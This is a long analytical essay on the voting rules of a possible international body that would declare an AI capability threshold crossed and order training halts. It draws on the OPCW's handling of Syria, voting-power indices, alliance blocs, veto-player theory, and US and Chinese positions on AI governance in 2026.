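A body set up to declare that an AI capability threshold had been crossed would invite the same dispute if its treaty gave it general powers to review compliance but did not mention findings. A government that opposed a finding could argue that the body needed a treaty amendment to make one, and could block the amendment if amendments required unanimous consent.

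### Votes on the money

Members still had to pay for the new investigators. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a budget that included their cost, with 27 in favour, five against and eight abstaining. The budget won 84% of the votes for or against but failed, one vote short of the 28 it needed.

The decision then went to the Conference, where abstentions do not count. McLeish reports these results from November.

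| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% |
| Fund for computer systems to carry out the June decision | 94 | 26 | 23 | 78% |
| Chinese and Russian plan for a working group to review how to carry out the decision | 30 | 82 | 31 | 27% |

Had abstentions counted as noes, the budget would still have passed, but the computer fund would have been two votes short.

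The October vote suggests that the June decision could easily have failed in the Executive Council, even though few of its members openly opposed it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted 27 states that regularly sided with Russia in OPCW votes and 38 that often abstained (FDD 2021). It urged the United States to lobby the abstainers, partly because abstentions make the Executive Council's threshold harder to reach. In the Conference, 27 opponents can block a decision only if fewer than 54 states vote for it. If the Conference instead required two thirds of all 193 members, the 27 and the 38 together would be just enough to block every decision.

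### Naming Syria and suspending its vote

The new investigators published their first report in April 2020. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind those attacks, disclose its remaining chemical weapons and correct its 2013 declaration. Syria did none of this. In a second report, published in April 2021, the investigators blamed Syrian forces for an attack on Saraqib in 2018.

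Nine days after the second report, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. No member had lost these rights before. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Once again, the proposal would have failed if abstentions had counted as noes, this time by four votes.

The share of votes in favour rose from 77% in 2018 to 85%, although the number of yes votes grew by only five. Most of the rise came from former opponents who stopped voting no. The Trench lists only two that switched to yes, Botswana and the Philippines, but eight others abstained, including India, South Africa and Viet Nam. Under the Conference's rule, each opponent who abstains instead lowers the number of yes votes needed by two. Supporters of a finding in a trigger body could therefore try to persuade opponents to abstain, since a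 government that would never vote against an ally might still agree to that.

Syria lost little voting power when it lost its vote, because it had been one of about a hundred states voting yes or no. It had voted on its own case in both 2018 and 2021, and neither result would have changed without it. Whether the accused government may take part therefore matters much less in a large assembly with equal votes than in a council of two or 15 members.

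### After the fall of Assad

Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor began cooperating with the OPCW. Inspectors visited sites they had never been able to enter, and in May 2026 the organisation announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, as Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

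The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, but members first had to change the condition for restoring them. The 2021 decision had kept the suspension in place until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed everything the Executive Council demanded in 2020. Syria had not done so, and in November 2025 the Conference therefore authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". The text of that decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), adds that it sets no precedent. *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised were still open in late June 2026.

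The governments had good reason to reward a new government that was opening its files. But they also replaced a demanding technical test with their own judgement of progress, and a body that had ordered an AI halt could do the same. A treaty may require proof of adequate safeguards before training resumes, but if members can later vote to change that requirement, enough votes to change it are enough to end the halt without that proof.

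### How far the comparison with an AI finding holds

An AI treaty that gave the United States and China vetoes in a small council might let other members bypass them in a similar way. The treaty would need to give broad powers to an assembly of all members, let a minority call a meeting, and have the assembly vote without vetoes. Governments that wanted this option would be wise to write it into the treaty, for example by letting a third of the members refer a vetoed finding to the assembly. The United States and China would probably insist on a clause that reserved findings for the council.

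Russia was protecting an ally in 2018, whereas the United States or China would be protecting its own companies and could threaten to leave the treaty. Russia's war in Ukraine may be a closer test. A Ukrainian national report accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents as weapons, which the Convention forbids. In November 2026 Britain asked other members to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Because the attacks took place in Ukraine, the 2018 decision allows the OPCW to help if Ukraine asks, even if Russia objects.

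Syria also did not control all the evidence, and the investigators reached their conclusions about Ltamenah without its cooperation. But an AI company under suspicion might hold the model, the test results and the computers needed to repeat the tests.

They could also take their time because the attacks had already happened. Seven months passed between the last veto and the June decision, and the first report came out three years after the attacks it described. A finding about a model in training would come too late on that schedule, since the developer could finish the training run and build a successor in the meantime.

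Identifying an attacker does not require the power to stop anyone. The OPCW needed investigators, money and a mandate, all of which a majority could provide. An AI halt would require a government or a company to give something up. The nearest equivalent in Syria's case is the OPCW Executive Council's July 2020 demand that Syria disclose its remaining chemical weapons. Assad's government let the deadline pass, lost its voting rights and still did not comply. The disclosures began only after insurgents removed it from power, more than four years after the demand.

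## Alliances and correlated votes

The coin-toss calculations assume that governments vote independently. But governments vote with their allies, and the members of a trigger body would also read the same test results. Both factors make their votes correlated, which changes how often a single vote decides the outcome.

Indices that combine the voting rule with information about alliances or preferences measure a posteriori voting power. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of power should include preferences at all. A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to supply this information, and it may be wrong.

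### Blocs in a council of 15

A bloc is a group of members who always vote the same way, so a calculation can treat it as one member with all their votes. Suppose that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council sit in a council of 15 with equal votes and a quota of 8, and that they vote as a bloc. The rule becomes

$$[8;\ 5, \underbrace{1, \dots, 1}_{10}].$$

The bloc decides the outcome whenever between three and seven of the ten outsiders vote yes. That covers 912 of their 1,024 combinations, so the bloc's absolute Banzhaf power is 89%, against 21% for a single member when all 15 vote independently. An outsider is decisive only if the others cast exactly seven yes votes, either from the bloc and two outsiders or from seven outsiders without the bloc. Each case can happen in 36 ways, so an outsider's power is 7%.

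A bloc doesn't always reduce outsiders' voting power, though. At a quota of 10, an outsider has 12.4%, slightly more than the 12.2% it would have if nobody formed a bloc. The five permanent members, voting as a bloc, have 62%, but their power to prevent action is 0.997, because a finding without their votes needs all ten outsiders.

The United States, China and Russia are unlikely to vote together on AI. Two rival blocs seem more plausible, so suppose the United States leads a bloc of six, China leads a bloc of five, and four members are independent.

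| | Banzhaf, quota 8 | Power to prevent, quota 8 | Banzhaf, quota 10 | Power to prevent, quota 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led bloc of six | 69% | 0.69 | 53% | 1.00 |
| China-led bloc of five | 31% | 0.31 | 47% | 0.88 |
| Each independent member | 19% | 0.19 | 3% | 0.06 |

At a quota of 8, neither bloc has a veto, since the members outside the American bloc have nine votes and those outside the Chinese bloc have ten. Raising the quota to 10 gives the American bloc a veto but not the Chinese bloc. However, a finding that the Chinese bloc opposed would then need the American bloc and all four independents, so a single independent could stop it by siding with China.

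Raising the quota from 8 to 10 weakens the independents most. At 8 they can often decide which bloc wins, but at 10 the two blocs together have enough votes and rarely need anyone else.

A bloc also lets some of its members control how the rest vote. Suppose the American bloc supports a finding only if at least four of its six members do. Three unconvinced governments can then withhold all six votes, which is enough to block a finding at a quota of 10. Without the bloc, blocking it would take six governments. The veto fails if even one member defies the bloc and votes yes, because the bloc then withholds only five votes and the other ten can pass the finding.

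### Dividing a bloc's power among its members

In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen worked out how to divide a bloc's power among its members. He called blocs that exist before the vote a priori unions. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes his value as a version of the Shapley–Shubik index in which blocs join "all or nothing" and members join one at a time within their bloc. This excludes any order in which an outsider joins between two members of the same bloc. In the example with the permanent members, only one order in 273 remains.

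Let $m$ be the number of blocs, counting each independent member as a bloc of one, and let $s$ be the size of member $i$'s own bloc. If $r$ other blocs and $t$ members of its own bloc have already joined, each swing has the weight in this sum:

$$\omega_i = \sum \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(s-t-1)!}{s!}.$$

If the five permanent members vote as a bloc, the bloc is pivotal in five of the 11 positions in which it can join. This gives it 45.5% of the voting power, which its members share equally at 9.1% each, while each outsider has 5.5%. Without a bloc, each of the 15 members would have 6.7%.

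An alliance can help a country that is not in it. Suppose the United Kingdom agrees to vote with the United States in the invented five-member body, which has votes of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 6.

| Member | Votes | Shapley–Shubik, no alliance | Owen value, US–UK alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| China | 3 | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| European Union | 2 | 23.3% | 16.7% |
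| United Kingdom | 1 | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| India | 1 | 6.7% | 16.7% |

Together the allies have five votes and need only one more, which India, China or the EU can supply. The alliance slightly increases each ally's power, but it more than doubles India's.

Owen added a Banzhaf version in 1982, now called the Banzhaf–Owen value. It keeps the other blocs whole but lets the bloc of the member being scored split in every possible way, with all combinations equally likely. Because every winning coalition needs a veto member, that member's score is the share of these combinations that win once it votes yes. *Necessary players and values* (2024) proves that this property and two standard conditions are enough to determine the measure.

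How members behave inside a bloc can matter as much as the bloc's size. At a quota of 8, the Banzhaf–Owen value gives each permanent member a voting power of 21%, the same as without the bloc. If the five instead settled their common position by majority vote, each would decide that position 37.5% of the time, and the position would decide the outcome 89% of the time, so each member would decide the outcome 33% of the time.

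An analyst needs to know which governments are allied, how firmly they stick together, and how they settle disagreements. Treaties and voting records give some evidence of alliances, but private promises leave little evidence. Owen's method also assigns each government to only one group, whereas Egypt, for example, belongs to both the African Union and the Arab League. Researchers have extended his method to overlapping groups, and *Implementing generating functions to obtain power indices with coalition configuration* (2015) gives a way to compute the results.

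### Looser camps and impossible coalitions

Governments may lean the same way without promising to vote together. Under Straffin's homogeneity assumption, all members share one probability of voting yes. A looser version for governments that lean the same way, partial homogeneity, assumes that each camp has its own shared probability and that the camps are independent of each other.

If the camps of six and five are this loose, and the four independents are equally likely to vote either way, belonging to a camp makes almost no difference to a member's voting power. At a quota of 10, a member of either camp has about an 11% chance of being decisive. Each independent has a 10.7% chance, compared with 3% when the camps vote as blocs. An analyst who mistook a shared leaning for a firm alliance would therefore badly underestimate the independents' power.

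The method needs data only on which governments judge by similar standards. But it also assumes that a camp's probability of voting yes is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and it is hard to see what evidence could confirm that for a body that has never voted.

Other models leave out coalitions that would never form. Roger Myerson's 1977 model links players who can cooperate and counts only groups whose members are connected by these links. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) combines blocs with a different restriction. It counts only the smallest winning coalitions, both between blocs and within them, and divides power equally among the members of each one. That suits parties dividing up ministries, which gain nothing from surplus partners, but supporters of an AI halt would want as many governments as possible to join them.

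Excluding coalitions that would never form can overturn a result about voting power. Suppose the American and Chinese blocs never support the same finding. At a quota of 10, the only winning coalition left is the American bloc with all four independents. The Chinese bloc then has no influence, and each independent has an effective veto, although its Banzhaf power was just 3% before the exclusion.

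An analyst would need strong grounds to assume that two governments will never vote together. Governments that have never done so may not have faced a question on which they agreed. Excluding a joint American and Chinese vote would also rule out the agreement that a trigger body is supposed to make possible.

### Distance between governments

The Owen–Shapley index places governments on a map of policy positions instead of sorting them into blocs. Each issue is a direction across the map, and the governments furthest along that direction join the yes side first. A government's index is the share of all directions in which it is pivotal. The method needs a position for every government, which researchers usually estimate from past votes, and it assumes that issues are equally likely to point in any direction.

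Consider a body of 15 governments with one vote each, ranked by their willingness to stop training, where a finding needs 10 votes. If coalitions are equally likely to form from either end of the ranking, the tenth member from each end has half the power and the others have none. But support for a finding would come only from the end most willing to stop training, so the tenth most willing government would decide it.

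A veto member gains power when its position is far from the others'. Suppose that three governments must all agree, and that their positions form a narrow triangle with two close together and the third far away, at a corner with an angle of 20 degrees. Although all three have the same veto, the distant government is the last to agree in 44% of directions, compared with 28% for each of the others. A veto member whose position lies inside the triangle formed by the others is never last, so its score is zero.

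This helps explain a result about the Security Council from O'Neill (1996), *Power and Satisfaction in the United Nations Security Council*. O'Neill adapted the Shapley–Shubik index to account for likely alliances, which he estimated from General Assembly votes since the breakup of the Soviet Union. He found that veto members in outlying positions, such as China, had especially high voting power, while members without vetoes had almost none.

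The second result is unsurprising, since the ordinary index already gives an elected member about 0.2%. Accounting for alignments also reveals a difference between permanent members, whom the Charter treats identically. But O'Neill's data are three decades old and come from an assembly where most resolutions are not binding. A government may vote quite differently on a measure that would stop its own companies' training runs.

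General Assembly votes also need careful handling because most measures of similarity ignore agreement by chance, as Häge and Hug warn in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*. If two governments each vote yes 90% of the time, independently, they will agree on 82% of votes. Häge and Hug add that agreement shows up only in roll-call votes, whose frequency changes over time. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) point out in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* that older databases omit resolutions adopted by consensus and cover failed drafts inconsistently. The gaps in failed drafts matter here because those drafts are where one would look for a blocking coalition.

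### How governments have voted on AI

In late November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports its scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release.

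China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted yes, according to the Russian news site Nakanune.ru (2026), which cited the news agency TASS. The United States, Britain and the European Union objected, as did Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand. EconoTimes then names Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway as countries that "also voted against", which implies that the objectors voted no. Kommersant reports that Russia's deputy ambassador also complained of Western votes against the draft. These accounts don't list every country's vote, so some EU members could have departed from the EU's position.

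If a council of 15 had seats in proportion to this vote, the supporters would have six, the opponents five and the abstainers four. These are the same sizes as in the two-bloc example, but here China is in the bloc of six and the United States is in the bloc of five. At a quota of 10, China's side would have the veto. With Kommersant's count, the seats would be seven, five and three, and China's side would still have the veto.

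Designing a trigger body around that result would be a mistake, because the vote was about the UN's role and several governments voted for reasons that had little to do with the dangers of AI. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before discussions there had begun. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue. Norway voted no only two months after its prime minister helped launch the September 2026 Call.

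Countries split differently in other UN votes on AI. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records a 2024 committee vote in which only Russia and North Korea opposed a text on military AI. The United States supported that text but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also joined Russia, Britain and France in opposing a text on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, the United Nations reported. When the General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, and only Paraguay voted no with the United States, AP (2026) reported.

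| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Opposite sides |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Both against |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Opposite sides |
| UN role in AI governance, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Opposite sides |

In the General Assembly's vote to appoint the AI panel, the United States voted differently from the other veto members. The split is on record only because the United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

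The United States objected to the panel on the grounds that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". It might object to a trigger body for the same reason, since the objection concerns international authority over AI in general. The four votes don't show how any government would interpret a test result, or whether Britain and Germany would side with the United States if an American model appeared to have crossed the threshold.

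### When everyone reads the same test results

A single vote's influence depends on how strong the evidence is. Clear test results can lead even rival governments to vote the same way, and one vote is then unlikely to change the outcome.

With 15 equal votes and a quota of 10, suppose that the evidence gives each member a probability $p$ of voting yes, and that they differ only in how they read it. One member's vote is then decisive with probability

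$$\binom{14}{9} p^9 (1-p)^5 .$$

The chance that one government's vote decides the result is 4% when $p$ is 40% and 12% when it is 50%. It peaks at 22% when $p$ is about 64%, because the other 14 members are then most likely to cast exactly nine yes votes. It falls to 9% when $p$ is 80% and 0.04% when it is 95%. A government's vote, and any pressure on it from allies or companies, is therefore most likely to change the result when the evidence leans towards a crossing but isn't conclusive.

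Before the tests, nobody knows how convincing the results will be. If every value of $p$ is equally likely, as Straffin assumed, a member's chance of being decisive is one in 15 at any quota. The chance that a finding passes also changes, because every number of yes votes from 0 to 15 is now equally likely.

| Quota | Chance of passing, independent coin tosses | Chance of passing, shared evidence of unknown strength |
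|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 37.5% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 6.3% |

High quotas are much less of an obstacle when members base their votes on the same evidence. The figures that treat each vote as a coin toss greatly exaggerate how hard it would be to reach 12 votes for a finding that most experts accept.

An alliance can undo this if its members ignore the evidence. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each honest member has an 80% chance of voting yes. If the American bloc of six votes no regardless, the finding passes 44% of the time at a quota of 8 and never at a quota of 10. If the Chinese bloc of five does so instead, the finding passes 68% of the time at a quota of 8 and only 11% of the time at a quota of 10, even though the bloc has no veto at that quota.

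Past votes alone may not show whether two governments are allies or just respond to the same evidence, since they would vote alike in both cases. A better test is how they vote when experts disagree or when the evidence goes against one of them.

Members who rely on the same evidence can also make the same mistakes. Suppose that no model has crossed the threshold, but there is a 10% chance that a flawed test makes it look as if one has. Each member has an 80% chance of voting yes if the test misleads them and a 40% chance otherwise. Raising the quota from 10 to 12 cuts the chance of a false finding only from 12.4% to 6.7%. Without the flawed test, the same change would cut it from 3.4% to 0.2%.

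A second test by a separate team could reduce the risk of a false finding more than those two extra votes. If each test has an independent 10% chance of being misleading, and members are misled only when both tests are, the chance of a false finding at a quota of 10 falls to 4.3%. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same methods or depend on the same company for access to the model, because the two tests are then likely to fail together.

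## Veto-player theory and the position of the status quo

The calculations so far start from the chance that a member votes yes and leave out the status quo that a finding would replace. A government compares a proposal with what will happen if the proposal fails, so it may block a strict halt and support a mild one. The political scientist George Tsebelis based his theory of political change on this comparison, in the 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems* and the 2002 book *Veto Players*.

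### Winset, core and agenda

A veto player is a person or group that must agree before the status quo, the policy already in force, can change. Institutional veto players get their position from a constitution, and partisan ones get it from current politics. In a passage that Hosli and Dörfler quote, Tsebelis gives the American president, House and Senate as examples of institutional veto players, and the parties in a Western European coalition government as examples of partisan ones. A trigger body could have both kinds. If a treaty gave Germany a veto, any party that could bring down the German government over how it voted in that body would also be a veto player.

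Each veto player has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best, and prefers outcomes closer to that point. The winset of the status quo contains every outcome that enough players prefer to the status quo, so if the winset is empty, nothing changes. The core is the set of policies that no proposal can beat. When every veto player must agree and the policies lie along a single line, the core is the stretch between the two outermost ideal points, because any move away from a policy in that stretch makes at least one player worse off.

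A new veto player whose ideal point lies inside the core has no effect, which Tsebelis calls the absorption rule. Suppose two governments want policies at 2 and 6 on some scale. A third government that wants 4 could block any proposal, but it would never want to block one that both of the others support. If it wanted 9 instead, the core would stretch to 9, and nobody could change a policy between 6 and 9. In the coin-toss model, however, a third veto halves the power to act whatever policy the new government wants.

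Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on their proposed council, and under a consensus rule each newcomer would get a veto. By the absorption rule, a newcomer whose position always fell between the American and Chinese ones would make the agreement no harder to change. But governments take different positions on different questions, so a country whose veto makes no difference in one vote may block a change in another.

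Whoever makes the proposal can pick their favourite outcome from the winset. This advantage grows with the size of the winset. Tsebelis argues that the government usually sets the agenda in parliamentary systems and the legislature usually does in presidential ones, the opposite of what the names suggest.

The theory therefore predicts that change becomes harder as veto players move apart, and that adding a veto player never makes it easier. The effect of cohesion, meaning how closely the members of a collective veto player agree, depends on the group's voting rule. If the group needs a two-thirds majority, cohesion makes change easier, because like-minded members are easier to win over together. If it needs only a simple majority, Tsebelis argues, cohesion makes change harder, because a proposer can form more majorities in a divided group. This last effect requires more than one policy dimension,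 because on a single dimension the middle member decides, however far apart the others are.

### How well the predictions hold up

Tsebelis tested the theory in 1999 on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties stood far apart passed few important laws, while those whose parties stood close together varied much more, and some also passed few. He had predicted the wider variation, because parties that agree can change the law but may not want to. In 2004 he and Eric Chang found a similar pattern in the budgets of 19 rich countries, where governments moved less money between areas of spending when their parties disagreed more.

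UN talks on cyber security also fit the prediction about distance. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, but the next group deadlocked over self-defence and international humanitarian law. The main powers were the same both times, but the second group's questions divided them more. The group had also grown from 20 experts to 25, so distance may not fully explain the deadlock.

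Steffen Ganghof argued in 2003 that veto-player studies have trouble identifying the veto players, justifying the treatment of very different ones as equivalent, and measuring what they want. The last problem is the most serious for a body that would declare an AI capability threshold crossed. Researchers who study parliaments can use independent surveys of where parties stand, but no such surveys exist for governments' positions on an AI halt. If an analyst infers a government's position from the proposals it blocks, using that position to explain the blocking is circular.

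Kaare Strøm argued that an actor needs a motive as well as an opportunity to use a veto. A coalition party may accept a policy it dislikes because it wants to stay in office. A government might also choose not to block a finding that a capability threshold has been crossed because it needs something else from the countries that support the finding.

### From no action to a full halt

Suppose the possible responses to a dangerous model run from 0, no action, to 10, a halt to all frontier training. A response at 3 might pause only the company that built the model. Two powers must agree to any change. One prefers a response at 3 and the other at 2, and each considers too much restraint as bad as too little.

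If the status quo is at $s$, a power with its ideal point at $x_i$ prefers every outcome between $s$ and $2x_i - s$ to the status quo. With the status quo at 0, the power at 3 therefore accepts anything between 0 and 6, and the power at 2 accepts anything between 0 and 4. Only outcomes between 0 and 4 can pass. The more reluctant power sets the limit, and if its ideal point were 0, nothing could pass.

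If the default is a full halt instead, both powers prefer every outcome from 0 up to 10 over the default. The winset then covers nearly the whole scale, and the proposer decides how far to relax the halt. The table shows what happens when a proposer makes one offer that the two powers can only accept or reject. The proposer might be one of the powers or an agency head who has no vote.

| Ideal points of the two powers | Default | Outcomes both prefer to the default | Result if the proposer wants 3 | Result if the proposer wants 9 |
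|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | Between 0 and 4 | 3 | Just under 4 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 10 | From 0 up to 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 and 0 | 10 | From 0 up to 10 | 3 | 9 |

If a finding automatically brings a full halt, the only possible outcomes are no action (0) and a full halt (10). The two powers at 3 and 2 both want some action, but they would vote against a finding because 10 is further from their ideal points than 0 is. A power would prefer a full halt to no action only if its ideal point were above 5. Under a treaty with graded responses, the same two governments could agree to a pause at 3.

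These figures depend on the assumption that governments dislike too much restraint as much as too little. If the power at 2 minded an excessive halt twice as much as an insufficient one, it would accept nothing above 3.

Supporters of a halt could use the table to argue for a treaty with a default of 10, but the powers would have to sign it first, and until they do, the status quo is 0. A government that looks ahead will consider where the proposer would move the policy. If the proposer wants 3, both powers expect to end up at 3 and have reason to sign. If the proposer wants 9, both expect to end up at 9, which they consider worse than no treaty, so neither signs. A reversed default can therefore hold two powers to a response they both wanted at the start, but it can't get them to accept a stricter one unless they misjudge the proposer.

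Governments can change their minds after signing, and then the default matters a great deal. Hosli and Dörfler explain that founders make institutions hard to change because they fear opponents will one day control enough votes to turn the institution against them. The founders therefore set high voting thresholds, and may later be unable to change the institution themselves. If two powers signed a treaty with a default of 10 when their preferred policies were 3 and 2, and one later came to prefer 0, it could not lower the policy from 3 to 0 without the other's consent.

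### An emergency change that lapses after 30 days

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a small version of this problem. In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the agency's technical staff, can alone change the treaty's compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters it regulates, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If the council does not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar 30-day power, but both the United States and China must agree to extend a change.

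In both drafts, the head of the technical staff sets the agenda. Let 0 now stand for the limits before the emergency and 10 for a stop to all the training those limits allowed. The table compares the 30-day expiry with an alternative in which the change to the limits stays until the council votes to repeal it. It assumes that everyone votes, that the council can only keep the change or restore the old limits, and that the middle member of the 15-member council has an ideal point of 3.

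| Strength of the emergency change | Simple majority, with or without expiry | Vetoes at 3 and 2, with expiry | Vetoes at 3 and 2, no expiry | Vetoes at 3 and 0, with expiry | Vetoes at 3 and 0, no expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Lapses | Stays |
| 5 | Stays | Lapses | Stays | Lapses | Stays |
| 8 | Ends | Lapses | Ends | Lapses | Ends |

Under a simple majority, the expiry favours neither side if all 15 members vote. It takes eight votes to keep the change and eight to end it, so the rule is its own dual game and the middle member decides the outcome either way. The expiry helps opponents of the change only when members are absent or the vote is tied.

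With two vetoes, the expiry always favours the country that wants weaker limits, because that country can end the change on day 30 by refusing to approve it. Without the expiry, the country that wants stricter limits could keep the change in force alone. If the two countries stand at 3 and 2, the expiry affects the outcome only for a change at 5, because they agree about the changes at 3 and 8. If one country wants no restriction at all, the expiry also affects the outcome for the mildest change.

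The expiry also affects what the head of the technical staff does on the first day. If both countries have vetoes and stand at 3 and 2, a change to just under 4 can last, but a change to 8 will certainly lapse. An official who wanted the strictest lasting limits would have to choose between stopping more training for 30 days and stopping less of it permanently, unless they could replace the first change with a milder one before it expired.

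The book's treaty doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. This is surely unintended, since it would make the council's approval pointless. The council's remedy would be to recall the Director-General, which takes two thirds of the votes. If all fifteen members voted, six could protect a Director-General who kept renewing a change that the other nine opposed. A sentence banning repeat orders would close this gap.

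A treaty could also let an emergency change fall back to a moderate level instead of the old limits. If a change at 8 fell to 2.5 after 30 days, two veto powers at 3 and 2 would not agree to move it again, because 2.5 lies between their positions and is therefore in the core. The same would be true if they stood at 3 and 0. But a power at 0 would refuse to sign a treaty with that clause, so negotiators could secure the clause only while both powers wanted some restraint.

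### The American and Chinese positions in 2026

The placements below are rough guesses, based on official statements from 2026, at where the two real governments stand on this scale. Neither government has said how it would respond to a model that had crossed an agreed threshold, and public statements are partly bargaining.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a February summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and that the technology's progress was "not a reason to pause its further development" (Anews, *US ‘totally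 rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). He wanted each country to make its own laws.

The best placement for the United States is therefore 0 for any halt that an international body would order. The administration objects most clearly to letting someone else decide, but it does not necessarily oppose all restraint. Kratsios also told the Council that the government had worked with AI companies on testing new models, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, and President Trump has persuaded companies to accept voluntary commitments on monitoring and outside auditors.

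China's position is harder to place. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for setting up a "consensus-based" global governance system as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response measures, according to the Russian technology site CNews, citing Politico. In late November he asked countries to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. China evidently wants more international machinery than the United States does, but Fu did not ask for a pause, and he gave development the same importance as security. A consensus rule would also let China block any finding it disliked.

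A placement of about 2 seems reasonable for China, though anything from 1 to 3 would fit the statements. Its relative position in the race could push it either way, because a halt would stop the United States from extending its lead but also stop China from closing the gap. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that Fu complained to the Council about "certain major Powers" that try to keep their technological edge through monopoly. A government with that worry might suspect that a halt was another way to keep it behind.

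With the United States at 0 and China at 2, the status quo is in the core and no international halt can pass, however mild. The American position alone is enough to block, so the result does not depend much on China's exact position, but it does depend on the American position being exactly 0. If the United States were at 1, any response below 2 could pass, perhaps a short pause while evaluators repeated the tests. A finding would also normally follow strong test results, which might themselves move either government.

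The two governments nevertheless agreed in September on a mechanism for telling each other about AI incidents and on a dialogue due in November. New York University's Center on International Cooperation describes this as a narrow deal. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump called for cooperation in "super intelligence". Yet on the same day Trump told the summit of Pacific economies there that the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle SI" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

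US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these agreements limits training, so they are consistent with an American position of 0 on a halt, though they suggest that more than one scale is needed.

### Adding a second issue

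Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second scale measures how much the two countries tell each other about AI incidents and test results. The United States wants 0 on restraint and 3 on information, while China wants 2 and 4. Both scores are now 0, and each government judges a deal by its straight-line distance from what it wants.

| Deal (restraint, information) | Distance from the American ideal | Distance from the Chinese ideal |
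|---|---|---|
| No deal (0, 0) | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Restraint only (2, 0) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Information only (0, 3) | 0 | 2.2 |
| Both (2, 4) | 2.2 | 0 |

The United States would veto an offer of restraint alone, but it would accept the same restraint packaged with information, because the package as a whole brings it closer to what it wants. The deal depends on which government makes the offer. The United States would propose information only, China would propose the package, and each would accept the other's proposal.

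The order of the deals also matters, because once the two countries have agreed to share only information, the United States has what it wants and China can no longer offer information in exchange for restraint. If the September agreement gave Washington most of the information it wanted, China would need something else to trade. But the most valuable concessions still in dispute, such as easing American limits on chip exports, are ones China wants from the United States.

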